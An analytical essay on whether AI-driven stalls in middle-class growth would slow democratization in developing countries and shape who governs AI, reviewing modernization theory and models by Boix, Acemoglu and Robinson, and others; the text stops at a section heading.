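# If AI blocks the growth of the middle class: the effect on democratization and on who governs AI

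## The question and its terms

Modernization theory is the view that economic development makes democracy more likely. Political scientists usually trace it to the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset, who set it out in 1959, and many of them think development works mainly through the middle class, which pushes authoritarian countries towards democracy as it grows. Many economists fear that artificial intelligence will remove the factory and office jobs that poor countries have relied on to build a middle class. If both groups are right, some countries that would have become democracies may stay authoritarian, and authoritarian governments would then speak for them when states make rules for AI.

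The argument has four links:

1. AI halts or sharply slows the growth of the middle class in developing countries (a "middle-class stall").
2. Growth of the middle class causes democratization, a country's move from authoritarian rule to a government that voters choose in competitive elections with a broad franchise.
3. Countries that miss this growth therefore stay authoritarian for longer.
4. That changes who governs advanced AI.

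Each link can break while the other three hold.

AI may not stall the growth of the middle class. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. The Bank's economists think AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close their gaps in power supply, connectivity, skills and institutions. But the percentages leave out jobs that a poor country might have attracted later without AI, such as those in call centers and garment factories. Growth could also stall for other reasons. *Striving for Economic Security* (Krah, Montalva Talledo and Tiwari, 2026) found that middle-class growth in East Asia and the Pacific outside China has already stalled,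 in survey data too early for generative AI to be the cause.

It is also uncertain whether a larger middle class brings democracy. World Data Lab (2025), a company that models consumer spending, estimates that roughly a billion people have joined the world's middle class every nine years since 2006. Over much the same period, the average person's level of democracy fell. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) puts it 30% below its 2003 peak, using work from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that scores countries with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. These world totals cannot show whether modernization theory is right, because democracy might have fallen further without the newcomers to the middle class, and the newcomers are concentrated in a few countries. India and China supply 61% of the people who will join the middle class or the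 rich in 2026, according to World Data Lab's *40 million people at risk of being pushed back* (2026).

Authoritarian rule may also end or last for reasons that have little to do with the middle class. Coups, lost wars and quarrels over succession bring down governments in both rich and poor countries. People whose hopes AI had blocked might rebel sooner than contented people. And because one dictator can replace another, a country can stay authoritarian for fifty years even if each ruler lasts only five.

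The argument is harder to extend to AI governance because nearly all frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) comes from companies under US or Chinese jurisdiction, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Neither country is a poor autocracy that has yet to develop a middle class. Nord and colleagues class the United States as an electoral democracy, downgraded from a liberal democracy in 2025. They class China as a closed autocracy, but its middle class already numbers in the hundreds of millions. Longer authoritarian rule in Ethiopia or Cambodia would affect AI governance indirectly, for example through votes in international bodies or the choice of whose AI to buy. It would not by itself give either country any compute, the specialized chips and data centers that frontier AI requires.

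### Who counts as middle class

Economists mostly define the middle class as people whose daily income falls between two limits. They state the limits in purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. Krah and colleagues set the limits at about $15 and $56 per person per day at 2021 PPP, according to Devdiscourse's *Escaping Poverty Is Not Enough* (2026), a summary of their paper. About 760 million people in East Asia and the Pacific, a little over a third of the region's population, had reached that standard by 2021. The lower limit is a measure of security, since households above it have only a low risk of falling back into poverty.

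The same reasoning gives a floor of $17 in Latin America, where 42.3% of people lived above it in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Regional Poverty and Inequality Update* (2025). For the whole world, Caballero and Sampaio's *How the world has achieved middle-class dominance, against the odds* (2025) set a lower floor of $13 and projected that the middle class would pass 4 billion people that year. A stall could keep the next billion people from joining it. World Data Lab's *Projecting the future of emerging markets* (2026) forecasts that the number of middle-class adults in emerging markets will rise by 930 million by 2036, while the number in developed countries will fall slightly.

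The minimum income economists use to define the middle class matters politically as well as statistically. Corvalan (2025), in *A Political Economy Definition of the Middle Class*, notes that one well-known study of developing countries counted households on $2 to $10 a day as middle class. Wietzke and Sumner (2017), in *The Developing World's 'New Middle Classes'*, regard people on such incomes as still vulnerable to poverty. They cite surveys from several Latin American countries in which people on $4 to $10 a day were more likely than either the poor or the better off to prefer populist and authoritarian forms of government. The expectation that the middle class will demand democracy is therefore harder to defend if the definition includes these people.

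Some income definitions rank people against one another instead of using a fixed income threshold. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) defines the middle class as the 40% of the world's people between the poorest half and the richest tenth. This definition can be used to measure the middle class's share of world spending, but not to tell whether the class has stopped growing, because it always contains 40% of people.

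Sociologists more often define the middle class by occupation. Professionals, managers, clerks and small business owners count as middle class because of the work they do and the schooling it takes, whatever they earn in a given year. Wietzke and Sumner explain that this definition fits many developing countries poorly, because poverty there fell as people moved into self-employment and services, without the large manufacturing and entrepreneurial classes that the sociological debates assume. Formal jobs and university degrees, the usual markers, are also too rare among people who have just left poverty to distinguish one household from another.

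The third definition is based on economic independence, above all from the state. It is the most closely connected to the historical argument. The sociologist Barrington Moore wrote "No bourgeoisie, no democracy", and his bourgeoisie was a class of people who controlled their own workshops, trade and finance, so they could oppose a king without losing their living. Independence differs from the security that the World Bank's economists measure. A civil servant with a good pension is very secure, but not independent if the government can dismiss critics. Political scientists call people in that position the state-dependent middle class.

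Corvalan proposes a definition meant to escape the arbitrary choice of thresholds. Take any slice of the income ranking, say everyone between the 20th and the 80th percentile, and let S be the share of national income that goes to it. Let G be the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person takes everything. Then fit a straight line,

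S = α + βG,

across many countries and years. For the poorest slices β is negative, since their share falls as inequality rises, and for the richest it is positive. Somewhere between lies a slice for which β is zero, and Corvalan calls the people in it the middle class. In 9,460 pairs of country and year since 1980, a slice that holds half the population satisfies the condition when it runs from the 48th to the 98th percentile, and one that holds 30% when it runs from the 65th to the 95th. The width of the slice remains a matter of choice.

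The political idea behind this definition goes back to Aristotle, who thought the middle moderated between rich and poor. People whose income share does not change with inequality have little to gain from a fight over distribution. Corvalan also finds that the statistical association with democracy depends on how the middle class is defined. The income share of the middle 60% has no significant association with any of four measures of democracy. The share of the group that is insensitive to inequality is positively associated with all four when Corvalan locates the group separately in each country, though some of these associations are significant only at the 10% level. Corvalan does not present them as causal.

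This definition is awkward for an argument about AI because it concerns shares. If AI held back every income in a country in equal proportion, the middle class measured this way would look unchanged.

### Three people

Definitions of the middle class differ in how they classify a call-center worker in Manila, a doctor in a Russian state hospital and a Gulf citizen with a government job, though all three would appear in newspaper articles about the new middle class.

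| | Income | Occupation | Economic independence | Insensitive to inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center worker, Manila | Depends on the household | Yes | Independent of the state, not of the employer | Probably |
| Doctor, Russian state hospital | Probably | Yes | No | Probably |
| Gulf citizen, government job | Yes, or already rich | Yes | No | Perhaps not: may rank too high |

The income thresholds apply per person, so the Manila worker's class depends on how many people the wage supports. If the wage is worth $40 a day, a worker living alone is well inside the East Asian band. With three relatives to support, each member of the household has $10 and the whole family falls outside the band. They would also fall short of $11.70 a day, the line above which the World Bank counts Filipinos as securely middle class or richer. Only 23.8% of Filipinos are above that line, according to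 Metrobank's *Nearly 30% of Filipinos at risk of slipping into poverty*. By the World Bank's poverty line for upper-middle-income countries, $8.30 a day, 58.7% of Filipinos are poor. Corvalan's wider slice begins at about the 48th percentile, so roughly a tenth of the country is poor by one definition and middle class by the other.

The doctor is the easiest case for a sociologist to classify, because medicine is a middle-class profession anywhere, but the hardest to fit into Moore's bourgeoisie. The state here owns the hospital and sets the salary, so a doctor who joins the opposition risks losing both job and income. The Gulf citizen is even further from Moore's bourgeois, because the salary comes from a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens' work.

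Of the three, only the Manila worker has a job that a foreign client could give to an AI system next year. The other two keep their jobs for as long as their governments want them to. These three people are invented, so they prove nothing about whole countries. But if the pattern is general, AI would shrink the part of the middle class that is independent of the state before it affected the part that depends on it, and counting the middle class by income would understate the political effect.

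### Lipset's claim

Lipset's 1959 article, *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, compared countries within two groups, one European and English-speaking and the other Latin American. In both groups the more democratic countries were, on average, richer, more industrialized, more educated and more urban. Lipset thought these four traits were so closely related that they amounted to a single factor, economic development, and summarized the finding this way: "The more well-to-do a nation, the greater the chances that it will ..."

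He proposed several mechanisms. Education broadens people's outlook, teaches them tolerance and makes them less receptive to extremist doctrines. Higher and steadier incomes let workers take a longer view and accept gradual reform. Development also changes society from a pyramid with a broad base of poor people to a diamond with a large middle class, which rewards moderate parties and punishes extreme ones at the polls. National wealth lowers the stakes of politics, because some redistribution does the rich less harm and officials who lose office can find other work. Richer countries also have more associations that stand between the citizen and the state. These check the government, spread opinions that it does not control and train people in politics.

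If the middle class stopped growing, these would not all weaken at once. Governments could go on building schools while AI took the office jobs that graduates had expected. National income might even rise quickly, with most of the gain going to the owners of a few firms. The parts of Lipset's single factor would then move in different directions. His comparisons rest on countries where the parts moved together, so they offer little guidance about which part matters most. He also did not regard development as sufficient for democracy, since Germany had the wealth, the cities and the schools, and its democracy still failed in 1933.

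### Becoming a democracy and staying one

The verb in Lipset's sentence is "sustain". A country that holds its first free elections has democratized. If it is still holding them thirty years later, democracy has survived there, which may have other causes. Some political scientists accept that wealth helps democracies survive but deny that it brings them about, and the dispute depends on statistical tests. The answer affects where a stall in middle-class growth caused by AI would most harm the prospects for democracy. If the middle class brings democracy about, the countries to watch are autocracies such as Uganda, but if it only keeps democracy going, they are poorer democracies such as Ghana.

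Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. They define an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, officials who hold real power, parties that can form and compete, and a reasonably level playing field in speech, media and civil society. A liberal democracy also has effective checks on the executive and a strong rule of law, and 31 of the 87 qualify. Among the autocracies, 35 are closed and 57 are electoral, meaning they hold multiparty elections but don't meet the standards for electoral democracy. The Philippines and Russia are electoral autocracies, and Saudi Arabia is a closed one. Measurement error could put 21 countries on the other side of the line between democracy and autocracy, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

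About 74% of the world's people, some 6 billion, live in autocracies, and 26%, or 2.2 billion, live in democracies. In 2016, according to Our World in Data, 3.9 billion lived in democracies. Most of the drop comes from India, whose 1.4 billion people are now counted as living in an autocracy. The largest recent change in these figures was therefore a failure of democratic survival in a country whose middle class was growing fast.

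## The case that a blocked middle class would halt democratization

AI could strip developing countries of industry, shrink their middle classes and make the authoritarian countries among them less likely to become democracies. Boix reached this conclusion in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) by adding AI to a theory of democratization he had developed twenty years earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson built a similar theory in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In both theories, a rich minority rules an authoritarian country and lets others vote only when it would lose more by refusing. A large middle class, which both theories define by income, reduces what the minority would lose by letting others vote. If AI stopped that class from growing, the potential loss would stay large.

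### What democracy costs the rich

In these theories, voters in a democracy redistribute income by taxing it and sharing out the revenue, so the rich pay in more than they get back. How much this hurts the rich depends on the level of income, inequality, and how easily wealth can move abroad.

A high level of income makes taxes easier for the rich to bear, as Lipset also thought, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Inequality increases the amount they lose. When a few people hold most of the income, average income is far above what the typical voter earns, so that voter gains from a high tax paid mostly by the few.

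Boix (2001) argues in *Democracy and Inequality* that the rich have less to fear from elections when they can move their wealth abroad. Plantations and mines cannot be moved, so voters can tax away most of the income from them, and their owners have good reason to keep the poor from voting. Voters who tax mobile capital too heavily lose it, so they settle for a lower rate. Boix thinks this may help explain why commercial Athens was partly democratic while Sparta was a tyranny, though two cities are weak evidence.

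In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the rich weigh what they would lose by conceding power against what they would lose by keeping it through force. The losses from repression include lives, damaged property and foreign sanctions. They expect industrialists to concede sooner than landowners, because unrest does more harm to a business that depends on cooperative workers and trading partners than to a landed estate.

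### The choice, step by step

Acemoglu and Robinson begin with a population that can threaten revolt. A war, a failed harvest or a depression makes it easier for people to organize, but only for a while. The rich can respond by promising to share more of the country's income, but once the threat passes, nothing stops them from breaking the promise. Giving people the vote is harder to undo, because voters then set the tax themselves. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". If people will not believe a promise, the rich have to choose between democracy and force.

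Let mean income be y and a rich person's income r. Voters set one tax rate t for everyone, and the government divides the revenue equally among all citizens. Taxes also waste some income, because people work and invest less. Suppose the waste is t² of national income. (Acemoglu and Robinson require only that waste grow faster and faster as the tax rises, and the square is a simple case.) A rich person pays tr and gets back (t − t²)y, so democracy costs that person

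t(r − y) + t²y.

Everyone else earns p, which is less than the mean. Raising the tax slightly costs such a person p and returns (1 − 2t)y for each unit of tax. The best rate for the majority is the one at which the cost and the return are equal:

t = (y − p) / 2y.

The further ordinary incomes lie below the mean, the higher the tax.

Suppose that mean income is 100, the rich are 10% of the population, and repression would cost them 10% of their income.

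| Share of income held by the rich | Income of a rich person | Income of anyone else | Tax the majority chooses | Rich person's loss | Choice of the rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 56 | 22% | 19% | Repression |
| 40% | 400 | 67 | 17% | 13% | Repression |
| 30% | 300 | 78 | 11% | 8% | Democracy |

Where the rich hold half of all income, each rich person would lose about 94 of an income of 500 under democracy. That is nearly twice what repression costs, so the rich use force. Where they hold 30%, each would lose about 23 of 300, and they concede democracy. They begin to concede when their share falls to about 34%. If their share were falling from 50% to 30% and AI stopped the fall at 40%, the country would stay authoritarian.

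The other variables can change the outcome too. If the rich in the most unequal country could move their money abroad, and voters therefore held the tax at 11%, the rich would lose 9% and concede. If AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 7%, even the rich in the most equal country would prefer force.

A small change in the rules would do the same. If voters could limit the transfers to people who are not rich, the majority in the most equal country would choose a tax of 15%. The rich would then lose the whole 15%, which is more than repression costs.

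The example also assumes that democracy would be enough to prevent a revolt, which is a demanding condition. In the most equal country, democracy raises an ordinary person's income only from 77.8 to 79.0. If a revolution let the 90% share whatever income was left, they would gain from revolting against the rich as long as the fighting destroyed less than 30% of national income. Once they had the vote, they would still gain from revolting if it destroyed less than about 29%. Democracy therefore prevents a revolt only if the fighting would destroy between about 29% and 30%. The model is better at showing the direction of each variable's effect than at predicting what a particular country will do.

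### How a middle class lowers the price

The rich's share of income falls from 50% to 30% if the people below them earn more. When farm workers move into factories and offices, their incomes rise towards the mean, so they want a lower tax. Acemoglu and Robinson thought trade would help, because poor countries have plenty of labor and little capital, and exporting labor-intensive goods raises their wages relative to profits. If robots in rich countries made those goods instead, this effect would weaken or disappear.

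A middle class can also make democracy acceptable to the rich by deciding elections, even if the rich keep their full share of income before tax. In the earlier example, the rich hold half of all income. If the other 90% of people are split equally into a middle class earning 80 each and poor people earning 31 each, the person in the middle of the income ranking, whose vote decides the tax, is middle class. Someone earning 80 gains little from taxation when the mean is 100, and chooses a rate of 10%. The rich then lose 8% of their income instead of 19%, so they accept democracy. The poor also benefit, ending up with 37 instead of 31. Acemoglu and Robinson describe the middle class as a buffer between rich and poor.

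Suppose AI takes the jobs of 10% of the population, and their incomes drop from 80 to 31 while the rich earn as much as before. The poor are now 55% of the population, so the deciding voter is poor and wants a tax of about 34%. The rich would lose about 29% of their income, so they would rather use force. The change would be more gradual in practice because real incomes do not fall into three groups, but a country could lose its buffer even if the incomes of the rich stayed the same.

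The middle class may fail as a buffer if it wants very little redistribution. The poor could then be so dissatisfied that democracy would not prevent a revolt, and in that case the rich in the model still use force.

Acemoglu and Robinson find a historical parallel in Central America and Colombia. Costa Rica and Colombia had a relatively large and prosperous middle class, especially of small coffee growers, and became fairly stable, though restricted, democracies. Guatemala, El Salvador and Nicaragua lacked such a middle class, and coups and repression ended early moves towards democracy in Guatemala and El Salvador. Five countries are too few to settle the question, and other factors also mattered. The United States, for example, backed the coup that ended Guatemala's democracy in 1954.

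In Boix's three-class game, democracy comes in stages. While the middle class is small and poor, sharing power with it would cost the rich a lot, and it has few resources with which to fight. As it grows richer, it becomes a stronger opponent and sharing power with it costs less, so the rich give it the vote and the two classes together keep the poor out. Full democracy comes only when the poor catch up too. This sequence resembles nineteenth-century Europe. In this model, the middle class is not a natural ally of the poor, because it does best when only it and the rich can vote. A stall in these gains could therefore stop a country at either stage. A small middle class might never win the vote, or it might win the vote and then deny it to the poor.

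Rulers may foresee that growth will create a middle class that demands democracy. Park (2023), in *Developmental Dictatorship and Middle Class-driven Democratisation*, models a dictator who must choose between the larger gains from such growth and a more stable regime with lower gains. If AI allowed growth without a new middle class, such a dictator could have both the larger gains and the stability.

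### AI in poor countries and in rich ones

Boix considers two ways AI could develop. In the one he thought more likely, which he calls quasi-automation, AI replaces all workers except the very highly skilled. Companies moved factories and routine tasks to poorer countries because people there worked for less. A plant that runs on robots gains nothing from cheap labor, so companies may bring production back to the rich countries where most of their customers live.

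Rich countries would then produce more with fewer workers, and conflict would stay mild if enough people could learn the skills still in demand. Middle-income countries that could afford to invest and innovate would keep growing, although they might first lose export markets. The others might never catch up. Boix is most pessimistic about the poorest countries, which would keep selling raw materials and tourism without ever building the factories that have usually been the first step out of poverty.

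A country that depends on raw materials also keeps much of its wealth in land and mines, which cannot move abroad. All three variables would then make democracy less likely there. Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile in general, because owners of digital know-how can use it almost anywhere, and this would favor democracy. But a country that owned little of this know-how would gain little from its mobility.

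The more radical scenario is full automation, in which production needs no workers and its owners receive all the income. Doctors and engineers would lose out along with clerks. The effect on poor countries would depend on the price of machines. If machines stayed expensive, industrial growth in middle-income countries might stop or reverse. If they became as cheap as mobile phones did, even poor countries might expand manufacturing for their own consumers, but the owners would still receive the gains.

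In 2021, Boix relied on forecasts that office and production work would be the easiest to automate and highly skilled work the hardest. He also cited a 2016 World Bank estimate that automation could take two thirds of jobs in developing countries over the coming decades, compared with 50 to 60% in Europe and the United States. By contrast, the Bank's 2026 figures for generative AI show a larger share of existing jobs at risk in rich countries than in poorer ones, so rich countries may be harmed first.

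He still expected rich democracies to survive, partly because they are rich. None of the 69 breakdowns of democracy that Boix counts between 1800 and 2007 happened in a country with an income above $10,000 per person. He also expected elections to help, because politicians who ignore the people AI has harmed risk losing office and so have a motive to fund retraining or restrict the technology. If their policies work, the conflict eases and democracy becomes stable again, which he calls re-equilibration.

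This can fail if the shock is too sudden or if wealthy donors have captured the politicians. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10 to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. Companies that need few workers may also stop supporting public spending on schools and health. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, are more worried about this than Boix. They argue that inequality gives the rich more political influence, which they use to block policies that would reduce inequality, and that mass job losses could speed up this cycle.

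No election forces an authoritarian government to respond in this way, and its ruling class may not feel the damage. Poor democracies hold elections, but they have less money and weaker administrations to act on the results. *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, the transcript of a talk at the AI governance research center GovAI, includes an estimate that a poor democracy has about a 6% chance of breaking down in any given year, compared with almost none for a rich one. At a steady 6% a year, the chance of a breakdown within a decade is 46%. By keeping countries poor, a stall would endanger existing democracies as well as prevent new ones.

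### When unequal countries democratize

If these theories are right, inequality should help predict which countries democratize, but it often doesn't. One reason is that the theories disagree about how the two are related. Boix expects more equality to make democracy more likely, while Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to be most likely at middling inequality. In their account, people in a very equal country have little to gain from revolt, so the rich never have to choose between democracy and force. They suggest this is why South Korea and Taiwan democratized late and Singapore has not fully done so. A statistical test that assumes a straight-line relationship would miss this pattern.

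Acemoglu and Robinson also note that their theory concerns inequality between the groups that compete for power. These groups may be ethnic or religious, and a Gini coefficient for the whole population can miss the gap between them. Both defenses are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to refute, because it can fit so many patterns in the data.

South Africa was still extremely unequal when it became a democracy in 1994. But sanctions and isolation had made repression harder to sustain, and the African National Congress had accepted constitutional limits that reassured the white minority. If foreign pressure and guarantees for the rich can substitute for a middle class, then blocking the middle class's growth would make democratization harder without ruling it out.

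Ansell and Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratisation* that people with growing wealth demand democracy to protect it from the state, not to redistribute it. In their model, a landed elite governs, takes a share of everyone else's income and spends none of it on public services. As industry grows, its owners and the urban middle class have more to lose and more money to resist with. They become more likely to rebel and to win, so the elite has more reason to share power. Income inequality rises at the same time, because these groups are pulling ahead of the poor. Unequal land ownership makes democratization less likely, because it strengthens the elite.

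Ansell and Samuels compare China in 1880 with Britain in 1867. China's Gini coefficient was only 0.24, because almost everyone was poor and only about 2% of the population counted as middle or upper class. Britain's was 0.51 in 1867, the year Parliament extended the vote. Sweden's rose from 0.44 to 0.49 in the late nineteenth century, before its first democratic election in 1911. Figures this old are rough, and China and Britain differed in many ways besides inequality. But they also ran statistical tests with two sets of inequality data and several measures of democratization, and found that land inequality was associated with less democratization and income inequality with more.

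On Ansell and Samuels's account, a middle-class stall would still be bad for democracy, since it would leave rulers without rich and organized opponents. Their account and Boix's make different predictions if AI enriches a few people and leaves the rest behind. If AI made several thousand software entrepreneurs rich while office workers lost their jobs, Boix would expect democracy to become less likely, because voters would want to tax the entrepreneurs heavily. Ansell and Samuels would expect it to become more likely, provided that the entrepreneurs were outside the ruling elite and feared it. If the profits went instead to the ruler's relatives or to foreign companies, no new group would have both a reason to resist the state and the money to do so.

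Even in Acemoglu and Robinson's framework, a poorer middle class does not always help the rulers. When the poor threaten revolt, a prosperous middle class makes democracy cheaper for the rich, and the rich lose that advantage if the middle class stops growing. When the middle class itself threatens revolt, the effect reverses. The smaller its share of income, the more it stands to gain from a revolution and the less likely it is to accept a promise of redistribution, so the rich may have to give it the vote.

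## The case that blocked hopes would destabilize authoritarian governments

If the middle class stops growing, people who studied for office jobs, or paid for their children to do so, may turn on the government when the jobs do not come. AI would then make authoritarian governments fall sooner, the opposite of what Boix expects. Whether democracies would replace them seems to depend on how developed the country already is.

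### Waiting for a turn

*The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) compares a growing economy to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. Both lanes run in the same direction, and both are stopped. When the right lane starts to move, the drivers still stuck in the left lane feel better because they think their turn is near. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect cheating, and some eventually cross the line between the lanes.

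People in a developing country care about the income they expect as well as the income they have. When a cousin or neighbor gets a better job, those left behind become more hopeful about their own prospects, and for a while the hope outweighs the envy. Hirschman and Rothschild call this the tunnel effect. They found signs of it in a 1961 survey of the favelas of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half of the residents said their situation had worsened over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most said industrial growth had benefited people like them, usually because someone else had found work.

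This tolerance runs out if the wait is too long. People can become angry without a recession or scandal, so rulers may get no warning. The "J-curve" theory of revolution, by contrast, holds that revolts come when a sharp downturn follows a long improvement. Applied to AI, the tolerance argument implies that anger could build without mass layoffs. It might be enough for call centers to stop hiring, so that each year's graduates had fewer successful friends than the last.

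Tolerance may also be absent from the start. Hirschman and Rothschild expect little of it where one ethnic or religious group takes most of the gains, where foreigners own the growing businesses, or where people put success down to favoritism. Authoritarian governments that hand out jobs and licenses are open to suspicions of favoritism. Most developing countries would also buy AI from American or Chinese companies, so few of their citizens could see its profits as a sign that they would prosper too. But they might blame the foreigners instead of their rulers, and a government could encourage this.

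The evidence that hope makes people tolerate inequality is better than the evidence that they turn angry when hope fades. The surveys from Brazil, Mexico and Puerto Rico found contented people who had not advanced much, but did not track whether they later rebelled. The civil war in Nigeria and the breakup of Pakistan, which prompted the essay, happened in deeply divided countries, where the theory predicts little tolerance of inequality to begin with.

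### Fear of falling

Hope matters to people at the bottom, but those already in the middle class can also fear losing their place. *Social Mobility, Middle Class, and Political Transitions* (Leventoğlu, 2014) adds this fear to Acemoglu and Robinson's model. In this version, a revolt by the poor succeeds only if the middle class, defined by income, supports it. Parents care about their own income and their children's expected income. Each middle-class child has some chance of becoming rich or poor, and otherwise stays in the middle class.

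Middle-class parents may prefer low taxes under autocracy today but want redistribution under democracy for their children. They cannot wait and ask for it later, because the rich cannot make a binding promise to redistribute.

In a simplified example with the same tax rules as before, 10% of people are rich and earn 520 each, 30% are middle class and earn 80, and 60% are poor and earn 40. The mean is again 100, and the autocracy levies no tax. In a democracy, the poor majority would choose a rate of 30%, which would leave a middle-class person with 77 and a poor person with 49. A middle-class parent would lose 3 for certain under democracy. Their child would also lose 3 if they stayed in the middle class, but would be 9 better off under democracy if they became poor. Ignoring the chance of becoming rich, a parent who gives the child's income the same weight as their own would prefer democracy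 if the child's risk of becoming poor is above 50%. If the child's income counts double, the threshold is 37.5%. Parents could therefore prefer democracy before anyone has lost a job.

When the middle class feels secure, the rich rely on its support, which weakens if its members face a greater risk of becoming poor. When the middle class feels insecure, the rich have to keep the poor content instead, and better prospects for the poor make that easier. An AI stall could hurt the rulers in both situations, since fewer middle-class families would keep their place and fewer poor families would rise. The basic model does not quite cover this, because it keeps each class the same size, so every family that falls makes room for another. Leventoğlu shows that the predictions also hold when the middle class grows in good times and shrinks in recessions, but a permanent loss of middle-class jobs differs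 from these temporary changes.

People who fear falling out of the middle class may support either democracy or authoritarian rule. Leventoğlu lists South Korea in 1987, Chile in the 1980s and Mexico in 2000 as countries where an insecure middle class wanted democracy. In Chile in 1973, an insecure middle class living under a democracy supported an authoritarian alternative. Much depends on whether people blame a democratic or an authoritarian government. If AI destroyed office jobs in Ghana, a democracy, and in Vietnam, a one-party state, Ghanaian voters might look for a strongman while Vietnamese citizens demanded competitive elections.

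There is some direct evidence that fear changes political preferences. Leventoğlu cites a study of Russia in the 1990s in which support for redistribution was strongest among well-off people who feared losing their jobs and wealth. The study was about opinions, though, and people can want more redistribution without being willing to join a revolt.

### What happens when a ruler falls

The political scientist Daniel Treisman has a different explanation of why countries can grow rich for decades without democratizing and then change within a few years. *Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020) calls it conditional modernization theory. In this theory, development makes a country ready for democracy, but the change usually comes only after a trigger, such as an economic crisis, a military defeat or the death of the ruler. This would also explain why income predicts democratization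 better over 10 or 20 years than over one.

Spain is the standard example. Income per person quadrupled under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, which lasted from 1939 until his death in 1975. A few years later, Spain was among the highest-rated democracies. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) lists 21 dictators under whom income per person rose above $6,000 in 1990 prices. In 16 of the 21, politics became freer in the decade after the dictator left. The average gain was 8.1 points on Polity, a 21-point scale of democracy, compared with 1.1 points for undemocratic countries in general. The exceptions include oil-rich Libya and Saudi Arabia.

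Treisman thinks a leader's fall matters because long-serving dictators are rarely reformers. Reform-minded rulers either democratize or lose power quickly, and those who remain are skilled at preventing change. Most also become less active after their first year.

A trigger can have different results in different countries because protest depends on people's expectations. Few will risk punishment unless they believe many others will join them. In a poor country, on Treisman's account, only authoritarian rule may be stable, so a shock replaces the ruler but not the system. In a highly developed country, only democracy may be stable. At levels of development in between, either can last, and a crisis can move the country from one to the other. Argentina alternated between democracy and authoritarian rule from 1912 to 1983, as its income per person rose from almost $7,000 to nearly $13,000, and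 has stayed democratic since.

Ryan Kennedy's 2010 study, which Treisman summarizes, found the same division in the effects of economic crises. Crises make a change of regime more likely, but richer autocracies tend to become democracies, while poorer ones usually get another authoritarian regime. Geddes's earlier review of the research, *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, concluded that transitions of all kinds are more likely in downturns and that democracy is more likely in developed countries.

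Treisman confirms Kennedy's result, but finds that a downturn leads to freer politics only if the leader loses office. Peaceful changes of leader also have a stronger effect than violent ones, which weakens the case that riots over lost jobs would bring democracy.

High income makes an autocracy more likely to democratize once something unseats the ruler, but fast growth keeps the ruler in place by raising government revenue and satisfying the public. Indonesia's income per person tripled under Suharto, whose rule looked secure in 1996. In 1998, after a sharp economic shock, protesters drove him out and the country became a democracy.

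Whether a stalled middle class would destabilize an authoritarian government depends on the rest of the economy. If AI replaced exports and national income fell, the government would have less money for soldiers and subsidies, and people without work would have less to lose by protesting. If AI raised national income while the middle class stood still, the government would have the money to buy support. Frustration would then be the only pressure left, and Treisman's evidence concerns crises that unseat leaders, not frustration alone.

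### Droughts and recessions

The effect of recessions on politics is hard to measure because politics also affects the economy. Investors may pull out when a government looks likely to fall, or return early if they expect reform. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, avoid this problem by studying rainfall, which no government controls, in sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2004. They compare each country with its own trend and remove shocks that affected the whole region.

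Among countries that were not yet democracies, 10% less rain lowered income per person by about 0.95% and raised the chance of a democratic transition the following year by 1.25 percentage points. Based on these two effects, a temporary 1% loss of income is estimated to raise the chance by 1.3 points, a large increase over the usual 3.6% a year. Countries count as democracies here if their Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10, is above zero. Because this is a low threshold, some of these transitions led only to partial democracy.

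The method works only if drought affects politics through income alone. Drought also sends young men from villages to cities, where it is easier to organize, and this could account for some of the effect. But in countries with small farm sectors, where drought had little effect on national income, Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect on democracy either, which supports their reading. One weakness is that the link between rain and income disappears when they use a different rainfall series for the same years, which they attribute to a shortage of working rain gauges.

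Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate changes in growth in 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. They also found that faster growth makes a move towards democracy less likely in the short run. El Amrani (2010), in *Growth is good for dictators*, reports that a recession that cuts an autocracy's growth by 6 percentage points raises the chance of significant democratic reform the next year by 8 points. That is again about 1.3 points for each point of lost income, though the two studies are not independent, since both use rainfall and many of the same countries.

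These results fit Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that a crisis gives citizens a brief advantage, which they use to win the vote before it passes. But an AI stall could last for decades, and Brückner and Ciccone point out that a permanent shock changes the balance of power permanently. Citizens can then keep demanding concessions without needing the vote to protect them, and rulers may offer transfers instead of elections. We therefore cannot use estimates from passing droughts to predict the effect of permanently lower prospects, for example by multiplying 1.3 by the income a country might lose to AI.

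The estimates also don't show how long the new democracies lasted. According to El Amrani, Burke and Leigh warned that shocks may determine when a regime changes but not whether the country ends up democratic. Brückner and Ciccone cite Madagascar and Mali as countries that held free elections after droughts in the early 1990s, but soldiers have since overthrown elected governments in both.

### More upheavals, fewer lasting democracies

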